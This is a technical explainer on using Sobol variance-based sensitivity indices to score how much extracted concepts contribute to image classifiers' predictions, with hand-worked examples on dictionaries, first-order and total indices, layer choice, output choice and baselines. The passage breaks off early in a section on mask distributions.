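# Sobol sensitivity indices as a measure of how much concepts contribute to a neural network's prediction

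## Concepts inside a neural network and why they need an importance score

Sobol sensitivity indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each of its inputs. Engineers and natural scientists use them to find which uncertain quantities in a simulation most affect its result. Since 2022, researchers have also applied them to concepts inside neural networks. A concept is a direction in a network's internal state that is meant to represent something a person can recognise, such as a saw blade or a tree trunk. Its Sobol index estimates how much of the variation in a prediction comes from that concept when an analyst randomly weakens all the concepts at once.

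Researchers became interested in concepts because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps, which colour the pixels of an image according to their influence on the prediction. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method for finding and scoring concepts automatically, describes an image classifier that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap shows which region influenced the prediction, but not what the network detected there. The two most influential concepts in the analysis looked like dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people wear to clear snow. People inferred these names from example images, because the network supplies only directions and numbers.

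### Activations, directions and coefficients

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the last layer before the class scores produces 2,048 activations per image.

An analyst who wants to study one layer cuts the network there. The lower part takes the image and produces the activations, a list *a* of *p* numbers. The upper part takes *a* and produces the output score *Y*, the single number to be explained. This is usually the logit of one class, meaning the raw score that the network assigns to the class before it converts scores into probabilities. Running the two parts in sequence gives exactly the original network. (Papers disagree on the letters: *CRAFT* writes *g* for the lower part and *h* for the upper, and a follow-up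 by some of the same researchers does the reverse.)

A direction at this layer is also a list of *p* numbers. It fixes the proportions in which the activations rise together. Concept methods look for a small set of *r* directions, v₁ to vᵣ, from which they can approximately rebuild the activations of any image:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uᵣvᵣ, or in matrix form, a ≈ uVᵀ.

The matrix *V*, with one direction per column, is the concept dictionary. The coefficient uᵢ measures how strongly concept *i* is present in the image. The analyst chooses *r*, normally far smaller than *p*.

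### Four ways of finding a dictionary

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that the main concept extraction methods all solve the same problem. Each collects the activations of many images into a matrix *A* and looks for coefficients *U* and a dictionary *V* that minimize the squared difference between *A* and *UVᵀ*. The methods differ in the constraints they place on *U* and *V*.

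K-means clustering sorts the activations into groups and takes the centre of each group as a concept. Every image gets a coefficient of 1 for its nearest centre and 0 for the others, so a picture of a dog on a lawn has to count as either dog or lawn.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, at right angles to one another, along which the activations vary most. No linear method reconstructs the activations better with the same number of directions. But the coefficients can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret. PCA may also miss a feature that appears in every image, because such a feature adds no variation. Fel and colleagues give the example of the dog's head in a set of dog pictures.

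Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both the coefficients and the directions to be non-negative. Concepts can therefore add to the activations but cannot cancel each other, which tends to yield separate parts. The activations must also be non-negative. Many networks meet this condition because each layer applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

A sparse autoencoder uses a small additional neural network, trained to compute the coefficients from the activations, and limits how many coefficients can be nonzero for any one input.

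Fel and colleagues measured the trade-offs of three of these methods, leaving out the sparse autoencoder. They used ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16,000 images per class. The figures below are for the last layer of ResNet50. Instability measures how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

| Method | Relative rebuilding error | Share of coefficients at zero | Instability |
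|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

NMF is only slightly less accurate than PCA and produces a much more stable dictionary, which is why the work on Sobol indices for concepts mostly uses it. However, all three reconstruction errors are large, so the upper part of the network receives noticeably different activations when they are rebuilt from concepts.

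### A small factorisation

Suppose that a layer has only three activations, and that an analyst feeds the network three crops from photographs of St Bernard dogs.

| Crop | Activations | Coefficient of v₁ | Coefficient of v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, indoors | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn only | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Head on a lawn | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The factorisation takes only the activations as input. With *r* = 2, it can return the directions v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 3, 1) and the coefficients in the last two columns. For the crop with both head and lawn, 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3), which matches its activations. The analyst then looks at the crops with the highest coefficients and names v₁ "dog's head" and v₂ "grass". PCA could not return this pair of directions, because they are not at right angles.

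Doubling v₁ and halving its coefficients would give the same activations, so the size of a coefficient is meaningful only relative to the length of its direction. Real data rarely factorise exactly. The usual algorithm alternates between solving for the coefficients with the dictionary fixed and solving for the dictionary with the coefficients fixed. It converges to a local optimum, so a different starting point may give a different dictionary.

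For a new image, the analyst keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the coefficients. An image with activations (4, 3, 4) gets coefficients of about 2.18 for the dog's head and 1.08 for grass, which reconstruct the activations as roughly (4.37, 3.24, 3.27). The difference between the original and reconstructed activations is the part the two concepts cannot express.

### Present in the activations, absent from the prediction

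The factorisation finds directions that help rebuild the activations, regardless of how the upper part of the network turns those activations into an output. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with the St Bernard, where a "grass" concept may be important for describing the picture's activations but not crucial for classifying the dog.

The small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the upper part computes the "St Bernard" logit as a weighted sum of the three activations, with weights 1, −1 and 3. One unit of the dog's head contributes 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 5 to the logit, while one unit of grass contributes 0 × 1 + 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The crop with head and lawn therefore scores 10 with or without its grass, although two of the three crops would be rebuilt badly without the grass direction.

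An analyst who only extracted concepts would see one that clearly represents grass and could easily conclude that the network recognises St Bernards partly by the grass in the images. Fel and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias, because the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the model uses to classify. A second step therefore has to score each concept by its effect on the output.

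### TCAV, a score from gradients

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such score, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). In its original form, the user supplies the concept. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and runs both through the lower part of the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

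TCAV then measures how fast the zebra logit would change if the activations moved a tiny distance towards "striped". For each zebra picture, it takes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this dot product is positive.

Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, a "dotted" concept scored high for zebras, but this test removed it.

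They also tested the TCAV score on a task where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on images without captions showed whether a network had relied on the picture or the text. TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of the two concepts mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

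Later methods dropped the hand-collected examples and applied the same score to directions found by clustering or factorisation. These methods share two weaknesses of the score. The first is that it counts only the signs of the slopes. If the third weight in the St Bernard example were 3.1 instead of 3, a unit of grass would add 0.1 to the logit and a unit of dog's head would add 5.1. Both slopes would still be positive for every crop, so both concepts would get the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the slope instead.

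Even when the score uses the gradient's size, the gradient describes the output only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the input. Suppose that a logit rises by 10 as the dog's-head coefficient goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat beyond that. For a picture with a coefficient of 2, the gradient is zero, though removing the concept would lower the logit by 10. Gradients in large vision models are also noisy, and Fel and colleagues argue that the noise in the TCAV score grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. These problems matter little at the last layer before the logits, because the upper part of the network is then a weighted sum, as in the St Bernard example, and its slope is the same everywhere. They matter for earlier layers, where the upper part still contains many nonlinear steps.

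### Moving every concept at once

An alternative to gradients is to delete concepts one at a time and record the drop in the output. This measures the effect of removing a concept entirely rather than changing it slightly, but it can miss concepts that act jointly. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for image regions in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*: hiding just one eye or just the mouth may barely lower the score for a face, while hiding both lowers it a great deal.

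The alternative is to vary all the concepts together and see which of them accounts for the variation in the output. The analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, called its mask, and multiplies the concept's coefficient by it. A mask of 0 removes the concept and a mask of 1 leaves it whole. The analyst then runs the upper part on the rebuilt activations, records *Y*, and repeats the process with new masks. For the crop with head and lawn, under the original weights, masks of 0.5 for the head and 0.2 for grass give a logit of 5, and so do masks of 0.5 and 0.9. Over many draws, the logit depends only on the head's mask, so the head accounts for all of the variation.

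Variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, measures how much the output moves. Outputs of 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, and outputs of 5 and 5 have a variance of 0.

### Where variance-based analysis came from

The idea of splitting an output's variance among its inputs long predates its use on neural networks. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, trace it to Pearson's 1905 work on non-linear dependence. It became a practical tool in the early 1970s, when chemists wanted to know which inputs most affected their models' outputs. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008), the chemists' method was effective, but it was hard to program, which limited its spread, and its original form could not compute the contributions of inputs acting in combination.

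The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' removed that limit. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proved that a function of many variables can be written as the sum of a constant, one term for each variable alone, one for each pair, and so on up to one for all the variables together. The paper also gave a random-sampling algorithm for estimating how sensitive the function is to any group of variables. An English version followed in 1993, and Razavi and colleagues date the full framework to that year.

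Computing every contribution to the variance separately soon becomes impractical, because the number of contributions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs already give 1,023 possible contributions. *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) introduced the "total effect" index, a single number for everything an input contributes, alone and in combination with others. An analyst can estimate it without computing the separate contributions.

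Saltelli and colleagues recommend variance-based measures because they work for any model, cover the full range of each input and capture interactions between inputs, but they note that the model has to run many times. The methods spread to hydrology, nuclear safety, epidemiology and other fields that depend on large simulations. In 2021, Fel and colleagues applied them to image classifiers by placing random masks on regions of a picture. A year later, *CRAFT* applied the masks to concept coefficients instead.

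## First-order and total indices, worked by hand

Random masks make the output score *Y* vary, and Sobol indices divide its variance among the concepts. Three concepts and a short formula are enough to show how. Suppose that a picture contains a tree trunk (concept 1), a saw blade (concept 2) and a chainsaw engine (concept 3), and that the "chain saw" logit depends on their masks as follows:

Y = 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃

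The numbers in this example are made up. With all three concepts fully present, the logit is 6. The trunk contributes up to 2 by itself. The blade and the engine together contribute up to 4, and removing either one loses all 4. The masks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so its variance is 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12.

### Splitting the output into terms

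The calculation starts by splitting *Y* itself. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, trace the method to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who introduced it in 1948 for independent random variables. The Hoeffding decomposition is the sum of single, pair and higher terms that Sobol' later used, written here for *r* masks:

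Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(mᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(mᵢ, mⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ᵣ(m₁, …, mᵣ)

Each subset of the masks has one term, with the constant as the term for the empty subset, so r masks give 2ʳ terms. Three masks give 8 terms, and the 25 concepts in Fel and colleagues' *CRAFT* experiments give 33,554,432.

Many sums of this form would add up to *Y*. For example, the last term could equal *Y* and all the others could be zero. Requiring each term after the constant to average to zero over any one of its own masks leaves only one solution. Any effect that a single mask can account for must then go into that mask's term, and the pair terms hold only what is left.

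The terms follow from averages. Write E[Y] for the mean of *Y*, and E[Y | m₂] for the mean of *Y* when m₂ stays at a given value and the other masks vary. Then:

- f₀ = E[Y]
- fᵢ = E[Y | mᵢ] − f₀
- fᵢⱼ = E[Y | mᵢ, mⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

The term for a larger subset is likewise the mean of *Y* with that subset's masks held fixed, minus the terms of all the smaller subsets inside it.

For the chainsaw, the constant is f₀ = 2 × ½ + 4 × ½ × ½ = 2. Fixing the trunk's mask gives E[Y | m₁] = 2m₁ + 1, so f₁ = 2m₁ − 1. Fixing the blade's mask gives E[Y | m₂] = 1 + 4m₂ × ½ = 1 + 2m₂, so f₂ = 2m₂ − 1. The engine's mask enters the formula in the same way as the blade's, so f₃ = 2m₃ − 1.

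The pair of blade and engine has E[Y | m₂, m₃] = 1 + 4m₂m₃. Subtracting the smaller terms leaves

f₂₃ = 1 + 4m₂m₃ − (2m₂ − 1) − (2m₃ − 1) − 2 = (2m₂ − 1)(2m₃ − 1).

The remaining terms are zero. For example, for trunk and blade, E[Y | m₁, m₂] = 2m₁ + 2m₂, and subtracting f₁, f₂ and f₀ leaves zero.

Much of the product 4m₂m₃ goes into the single-mask terms, because increasing the blade mask raises the logit on average over all engine masks. The pair term corrects that average. It is positive when both masks lie on the same side of ½ and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

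### Why the variances add up

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, turn this sum into a division of the variance. They square both sides, subtract f₀² from both, take the mean of both, and then use the fact that a quantity with mean zero has a variance equal to the mean of its square. Squaring the sum also produces products of different terms, and the argument works only if each of these products averages to zero.

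The product f₂ × f₂₃ = (2m₂ − 1)²(2m₃ − 1) averages to zero because, for any fixed m₂, its last factor averages to zero over m₃. The same argument works for every pair of different terms. Their subsets differ by at least one mask, and averaging over that mask first makes the term that contains it zero while the other term stays constant.

This step requires independent masks, because m₃ must have the same distribution for every value of m₂. If the blade and engine masks were always equal, the product f₂ × f₃ would be (2m₂ − 1)², which averages 1/3, and the separate variances would no longer add up to the variance of *Y*. The analyst draws the masks, so they can be made independent even when blades and engines nearly always appear together in photographs. Dependent concepts still cause other problems.

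The other condition is that *Y* has a finite variance, since otherwise there is no total to split into shares. Networks built from continuous operations meet this condition because their output stays bounded when every mask lies between 0 and 1. The variance must also be greater than zero, because the indices divide by it.

In the example, each single-mask term has the form 2m − 1, with variance 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. The pair term has variance 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total variance is 3 × 1/3 + 1/9 = 10/9. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the mean of Y² is 4/3 + 2 + 16/9 = 46/9, and subtracting the squared mean, 36/9, leaves 10/9.

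The Sobol index of a subset is the variance of its term divided by the variance of *Y*.

| Subset | Term | Variance | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 2m₁ − 1 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Blade | 2m₂ − 1 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Engine | 2m₃ − 1 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Blade and engine | (2m₂ − 1)(2m₃ − 1) | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Trunk and blade; trunk and engine; all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All subsets** | | **10/9** | **1.00** |

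The indices over all subsets always sum to 1, because the variances of the terms sum to Var(Y). None can be negative. The shares in the table are for uniform masks. Masks that only switch concepts on or off would give different shares.

Fel and colleagues' 2021 paper on image regions gives an incorrect formula for the indices of subsets of three or more masks. The numerator should be Var(E[Y | the subset's masks]) minus the variance of every smaller *term* inside the subset, but the paper subtracts Var(E[Y | …]) for every smaller subset. The two versions agree for single masks and pairs. For three or more masks, the paper's version subtracts the same single-mask effects several times. Applied to all three chainsaw masks, it gives −1.8 for an index that is really 0. The error does not affect their method, which uses only the first-order and total indices.

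### The first-order index

The first-order index of concept *i* is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | mᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To compute the numerator, we fix mask *i* at one value, average *Y* over all the other masks, and repeat this for every value of mᵢ. The averages form a curve, and the numerator is the variance of that curve. For the blade, the curve is 1 + 2m₂, which rises from 1 to 3 and has a variance of 1/3. Dividing by the total variance, 10/9, gives 0.30. This matches the table because E[Y | mᵢ] is fᵢ plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the variance.

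*Introduction to Sensitivity Analysis*, the opening chapter of the *Primer* by Saltelli and colleagues, explains the first-order index graphically. It plots *Y* against one input for many random draws, cuts the points into thin vertical slices, and takes the mean of *Y* in each slice. The first-order index measures how much those means vary between slices.

It also measures how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if one mask stopped varying. This follows from a standard identity, the law of total variance:

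Var(E[Y | mᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | mᵢ)] = Var(Y)

The second term on the left is the average variance that remains when mask *i* is fixed, so the first term is the expected reduction in variance. Suppose the blade's mask is fixed at m₂. The trunk then contributes a variance of 1/3 and the engine contributes (4m₂)²/12, so the remaining variance is 1/3 + 4m₂²/3. Its average over all values of m₂ is 7/9. Fixing the blade's mask therefore reduces the variance from 10/9 to 7/9 on average, or by 30%.

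The words "on average" are necessary because fixing m₂ at a particular value can raise the variance. The variance drops to 1/3 if the analyst removes the blade (m₂ = 0), but rises to 5/3 if the analyst leaves it whole (m₂ = 1), because the engine then has its full effect. Any fixed value above about 0.76 raises the variance. *Introduction to Sensitivity Analysis* gives this possibility as one reason for averaging over all the values at which an input could be fixed, since the average can never exceed Var(Y).

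All three concepts have the same first-order index, although removing the trunk from the intact picture lowers the logit by 2 and removing the blade lowers it by 4. The index reflects only the blade's average effect over all engine masks. Because those masks have a mean of ½, the blade's average effect is half of 4, or 2, the same as the trunk's.

### The total index

The total index of concept *i* is

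STᵢ = E[Var(Y | m₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where m₋ᵢ stands for every mask except mask *i*. This time the analyst holds all the *other* masks still, lets mask *i* vary alone, and records the variance of *Y*. The numerator is the mean of that variance over all settings of the other masks.

With the trunk and engine masks fixed, the logit changes by 4m₃ as the blade goes from absent to whole. The logit's variance is then (4m₃)²/12 = 4m₃²/3, which averages 4/9 over the engine's masks. Dividing by the total variance, 10/9, gives the blade a total index of 0.40. The engine's is also 0.40, by symmetry. The trunk changes the logit by 2 whatever the other masks are, so its numerator is 2²/12 = 1/3 and its total index is 0.30.

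| Concept | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blade | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Engine | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Sum** | **0.90** | **1.10** |

The total index also equals the sum of the Sobol indices of every subset that contains concept *i*. To see why, consider E[Y | m₋ᵢ], the mean of *Y* over mask *i* alone. Every term that contains mᵢ averages to zero, and every other term stays as it was. Var(E[Y | m₋ᵢ]) is therefore the combined variance of the terms without mᵢ. By the law of total variance, what remains is E[Var(Y | m₋ᵢ)], so this must be the combined variance of the terms with mᵢ. For the blade:

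ST₂ = S₂ + S₁₂ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.40

Papers on concepts use both forms of the total index. *CRAFT* defines it using the mean of the variances. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which derives Sobol indices for concepts step by step, also presents it as the sum over subsets.

STᵢ is the sum of the indices of all subsets that contain i, and Sᵢ is one of those indices. No index is negative, so STᵢ is at least Sᵢ. The indices of all the subsets add up to 1, so STᵢ is at most 1. Hence 0 ≤ Sᵢ ≤ STᵢ ≤ 1.

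The two indices show how much variance each concept shares with others, but not which others. In the chainsaw table, the blade and the engine are the only concepts whose two indices differ, so they must interact with each other. With more concepts, it is usually harder to tell which ones interact.

### What the columns add up to

The first-order indices of the chainsaw sum to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 comes from the interaction between blade and engine. The sum reaches 1 only when *Y* is additive, meaning it is a constant plus a separate function of each mask. These functions can be nonlinear, as in m₁² + m₂². The product m₁m₂ is not additive.

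The total indices sum to 1.10 because the 0.10 counts once for the blade and again for the engine. In general, variance that belongs to a term with *k* masks counts *k* times. The totals therefore sum to 1 for an additive output and to more than 1 for any other. The largest possible sum is *r*, which occurs when all the variance lies in the term for all *r* masks, giving every concept a total index of 1. Total indices can rank concepts, but a pie chart of them would be misleading because they can sum to more than 1.

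*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives a larger example. The output is a product of eight factors, each controlled by one variable. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2 and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two strong variables and 0.021 for each of the six weak ones, which add up to about 0.78. The interaction between the two strong variables accounts for another 0.110. The rest of the variance comes from many small terms, none above 0.007. The total indices are about 0.50 for each strong variable and 0.04 for each weak one, for a sum of about 1.24. Both indices separate the strong variables from the weak ones here, whereas in the chainsaw example only the total index distinguishes the blade from the trunk.

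### Which question each index answers

Engineers use the two indices for different decisions. *Introduction to Sensitivity Analysis* pairs the first-order index with deciding which uncertain input to measure next. The engineer looks for the input whose true value, once known, would most reduce the uncertainty in the result. The total index suits simplifying a model, where the engineer looks for inputs that can be fixed at any value in their range without noticeably changing the result.

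The analyst makes up the masks, so they have no true value to discover. For concepts, the first-order index is better understood as a measure of how well one mask predicts the output. The best guess from mask *i* alone is E[Y | mᵢ], and Sᵢ is the share of the variance that this guess explains. The question about simplifying still applies, since an analyst often wants to know which concepts have little effect on the prediction. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) describes the total index in these terms, as the share of variance that would remain on average if one input varied freely and all the others stayed fixed. *CRAFT* and *FACE* (2025), a later method for extracting concepts, both use the total index as their importance score.

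A concept can have a first-order index of zero and still affect the prediction. Suppose Y = m₂(2m₃ − 1), so that concept 2 raises the logit when concept 3 is strong and lowers it by as much when concept 3 is weak. The effects of concept 2 cancel when averaged over m₃, so S₂ = 0, but its total index is 0.25. *Introduction to Sensitivity Analysis* gives a similar example, a composite score in which uncertain weights multiply uncertain indicators that average zero. The most influential weight has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.578.

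A total index of zero means that mask *i* never changes the output, whatever the settings of the other masks. The index's numerator is an average of variances, and variances cannot be negative, so the average is zero only if every variance is zero. Conversely, if mask *i* never changes the output, every variance is zero, and so is the total index.

The masks vary a concept only between absent and its strength in the image, so a total index of zero doesn't show what would happen if the concept were stronger. A concept with a coefficient of zero in the image also gets a total index of zero, since multiplying zero by a mask changes nothing, but the network might still rely on that concept in other images.

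In practice, total indices are more often small than exactly zero, and Sobol′ proved bounds on the error from treating a small one as zero. The error is the mean squared difference between the original output and the output with mask *i* fixed, divided by Var(Y), so replacing *Y* by its mean would give an error of 1. The error is at least STᵢ whatever the fixed value. If the analyst picks that value at random, the error has at least a 50% chance of being below three times STᵢ.

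Removing a concept sets its mask to 0, the edge of the range, where the error can be larger. Fixing the trunk's mask at ½ gives an error of 0.30, which equals its total index. Fixing it at 0 changes the logit by 2m₁, whose square averages 4/3, so the error is 4/3 ÷ 10/9 = 1.2. This is four times the total index and larger than the error from replacing the logit by its mean.

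## Setting up the calculation on a trained network

In the chainsaw example, a short formula gave the logit for any combination of masks. A trained network has no such formula, so the analyst runs its upper part on masked concepts and records the result. Fel and colleagues used the procedure below in CRAFT. Several of its steps involve choices that can change the indices for the same network.

### From images to masked logits

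The analyst picks a class, such as "shovel", and collects images that the network assigns to it, whatever they really show. Fel and colleagues stress choosing images by the network's prediction because the aim is to understand the model, not the people who labelled the data. Using only correctly classified images could hide the model's biases and failures. In the instructions for their released code, they advise using at least 500 images.

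The next step is to cut the images into crops and enlarge each crop to the network's input size. A crop often shows only part of a scene, such as a blade without the person holding it, which makes separate concepts easier to find. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the space around them with a fixed value, which could itself affect the activations. Rectangular crops need no filling, and developers commonly train modern networks on crops anyway. For example, *Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI* (Poeta, 2024), a university exercise, starts with 300 pictures of rabbits, each 256 by 256 pixels, and takes nine crops of 80 by 80 pixels from each, or 2,700 in total.

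The lower part of the network then turns every crop into activations. A convolutional network computes activations at many positions across the picture, and CRAFT averages them over the positions to get one list per crop. In the rabbit exercise, this gives a matrix of 2,700 rows and 2,048 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this matrix with 10 concept directions and 10 coefficients per crop.

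The analyst uses the crops only to build the dictionary and to show people what each concept looks like. To score the concepts, the analyst runs the lower part of the network on each whole image and solves for that image's coefficients, keeping the dictionary fixed.

The analyst then masks these coefficients and rebuilds the activations:

ã = m₁u₁v₁ + m₂u₂v₂ + … + mᵣuᵣvᵣ

The upper part takes ã as its input, and its logit for the chosen class is *Y*. The lower part does not have to run again, because the masks change only the coefficients.

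Two checks are worth making before masking. First, the two parts of the network, run in sequence, should give the same logits as the original. If the code creates a new final layer instead of copying the trained one, it will run without an error, but the scores will describe a random classifier. Second, the logit with all masks set to 1 should be close to the original. It will differ somewhat because the dictionary cannot express everything in the activations, but if it differs a lot, the indices describe a prediction the network did not make.

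One possible remedy is to add the missing part of the activations back as a constant, so that masks of 1 restore the original activations exactly. When the upper part of the network is a weighted sum, this shifts the logit by the same amount for every mask and leaves the indices unchanged. When the upper part is nonlinear, the indices can change.

### The astronaut labelled "shovel"

The best-known result of this procedure comes from an image of an astronaut that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. Fel and colleagues identify dirt and ski trousers as the main concepts and show where each one occurs in the image. They do this by applying ordinary heatmap methods to a concept's coefficient instead of the logit, so the map marks the pixels that make the coefficient high.

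They think the training images probably included no astronaut's trousers, and that the network responded to them as it does to ski trousers. Selecting images by their true labels would have left this picture out of the "shovel" set.

The concept names should be read with caution, because a dictionary built from pictures that the network classifies as "shovel" contains only directions that help describe such pictures. When the analyst solves for the astronaut's coefficients, the spacesuit can only be represented by those directions or left out, so "ski trousers" may be just the closest match available. A high index means that weakening this direction changes the "shovel" logit, which is evidence about the network and not just about the dictionary. Removing both concepts from the astronaut's activations and checking whether the network still predicts "shovel" would be a more direct test.

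### The layer

In the documentation for their Xplique software library, Fel and colleagues strongly recommend cutting the network just before the step that averages activations over positions. In ResNet50, the part above the cut then consists only of this averaging and a weighted sum. The logit is therefore additive in the masks, so the Sobol indices can be calculated with a formula instead of random sampling.

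Let kᵢ be the amount that one unit of concept *i* adds to the logit. In the St Bernard example, this was 5 for the dog's head and 0 for grass. With a constant *b*, the logit is

Y = b + k₁u₁m₁ + k₂u₂m₂ + … + kᵣuᵣmᵣ.

Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so concept *i* contributes a variance of (kᵢuᵢ)²/12. The twelfths cancel when we divide by the total:

Sᵢ = STᵢ = (kᵢuᵢ)² / [(k₁u₁)² + … + (kᵣuᵣ)²]

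The first-order and total indices are equal because a weighted sum has no interactions. If one concept adds 3 to the logit and another adds 1, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. These values would not change if the first concept subtracted 3, because squaring removes the sign. At this layer, an analyst could instead report the contributions kᵢuᵢ, which keep their signs and add up to the logit minus the constant.

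Finding interactions requires cutting the network earlier, so that the upper part contains nonlinear steps. Those steps usually need the activations at every position in the image, not just their average. Each concept then has one coefficient per position, and a single mask must multiply all of them to remove the concept from the whole image.

The layer also affects which concepts the factorisation can find. A classifier has to separate its classes with a weighted sum at the end, so images of the same class become more alike as they pass through the layers. Concepts that were distinct in an earlier layer can merge into one that people find hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from a layer near the output. They pick a concept that is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, and factorise those crops' activations at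 an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

This makes the choice of layer less arbitrary for someone who wants to understand the concepts, but it doesn't give a single set of indices across layers. Masks at an earlier layer vary different quantities, and those quantities pass through more of the network, so the indices of the sub-concepts don't necessarily add up to the index of the concept they came from.

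### Logit or probability

CRAFT explains the logit of one class. Interpreto, FOR-SIGHT-AI's library for explaining text models, also uses the logit by default, but users can choose the probability or its logarithm instead.

One reason to prefer the logit is that the probability of a class depends on the logits of all the classes. Suppose a patch of lawn has no effect on the "chain saw" logit but raises the "lawn mower" logit. Its index is then zero for the "chain saw" logit but positive for the "chain saw" probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

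Probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1, which creates interactions that the logit does not have. Suppose two concepts each add 4 to the "chain saw" logit, and the only rival class always has a logit of 2. Each mask is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The "chain saw" logit is 0 with neither concept, 4 with one and 8 with both, so it is additive and each concept has an index of 0.5. The probabilities are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, so adding one concept raises the probability by 0.76 and adding the other raises it by only 0.12 more. For the probability, the first-order indices are 0.39 each, and the remaining 21% of the variance is an interaction that comes from converting logits to probabilities, not from inside the network.

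A class's logit, however, doesn't show how that class compares with the others. A concept that raises all the logits by the same amount gets a positive index, although it changes neither the probabilities nor the predicted class. The difference between two logits is a better output for explaining why the network chose "shovel" over another class, because effects common to both classes cancel. This difference is still additive if the upper part is a weighted sum.

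### What replaces a removed concept

CRAFT removes a concept by setting its coefficient to zero. This is a special case of a more general formula that Fel and colleagues give in their derivation, in which the masked coefficient is

mᵢuᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μ.

The baseline μ is the value that the coefficient takes when the mask is 0.

In their earlier work on image regions, Fel and colleagues applied the same formula to pixels, where choosing a baseline is awkward because a pixel value of zero is black, and a network can respond to a black patch. They mention blurring a region as an alternative. Zero has a clearer meaning for the coefficients of a non-negative factorisation, because it is the lowest possible value and, as the ResNet50 comparison showed, a common one. PCA coefficients can be negative, so zero falls somewhere in the middle of their range, and setting a coefficient to zero does not necessarily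 remove anything.

The other natural baseline is the concept's average coefficient over the class, which requires a separate μ for each concept. The indices then measure the effect of the image's departure from the class average rather than the effect of removing the concept. Suppose that two concepts each add 1 to the logit per unit, the upper part is a weighted sum, and an image has coefficients of 4 and 2. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are 4 and 2, and the indices are 16/20 = 0.80 and 4/20 = 0.20. If the baselines are instead class averages of 4 and 1, the first coefficient stays at 4 whatever its mask is, while the second varies between 1 and 2, so the indices become 0 and 1.

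A baseline of zero is better for finding which concepts the logit depends on, while the class average is better for finding what sets the image apart from others in its class. With the class average, a low index doesn't mean that the network ignores the concept. The class average also keeps the rebuilt activations closer to those of real images, whereas zeroing many concepts at once can produce activations unlike any that the network normally handles.

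### The distribution of the masks

CRAFT draws mask values uniformly between 0 and 1. In their 2021 paper, Fel and colleagues argued that such masks explore a model's response more finely than the masks used by earlier methods, which only switch a region on or off. But on-off masks are easier to interpret, since each concept is either absent or at full strength, and they are the only option for some inputs, such as words, which are either in a sentence or not.

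The choice affects the indices, as the chainsaw formula shows:

Y = 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃

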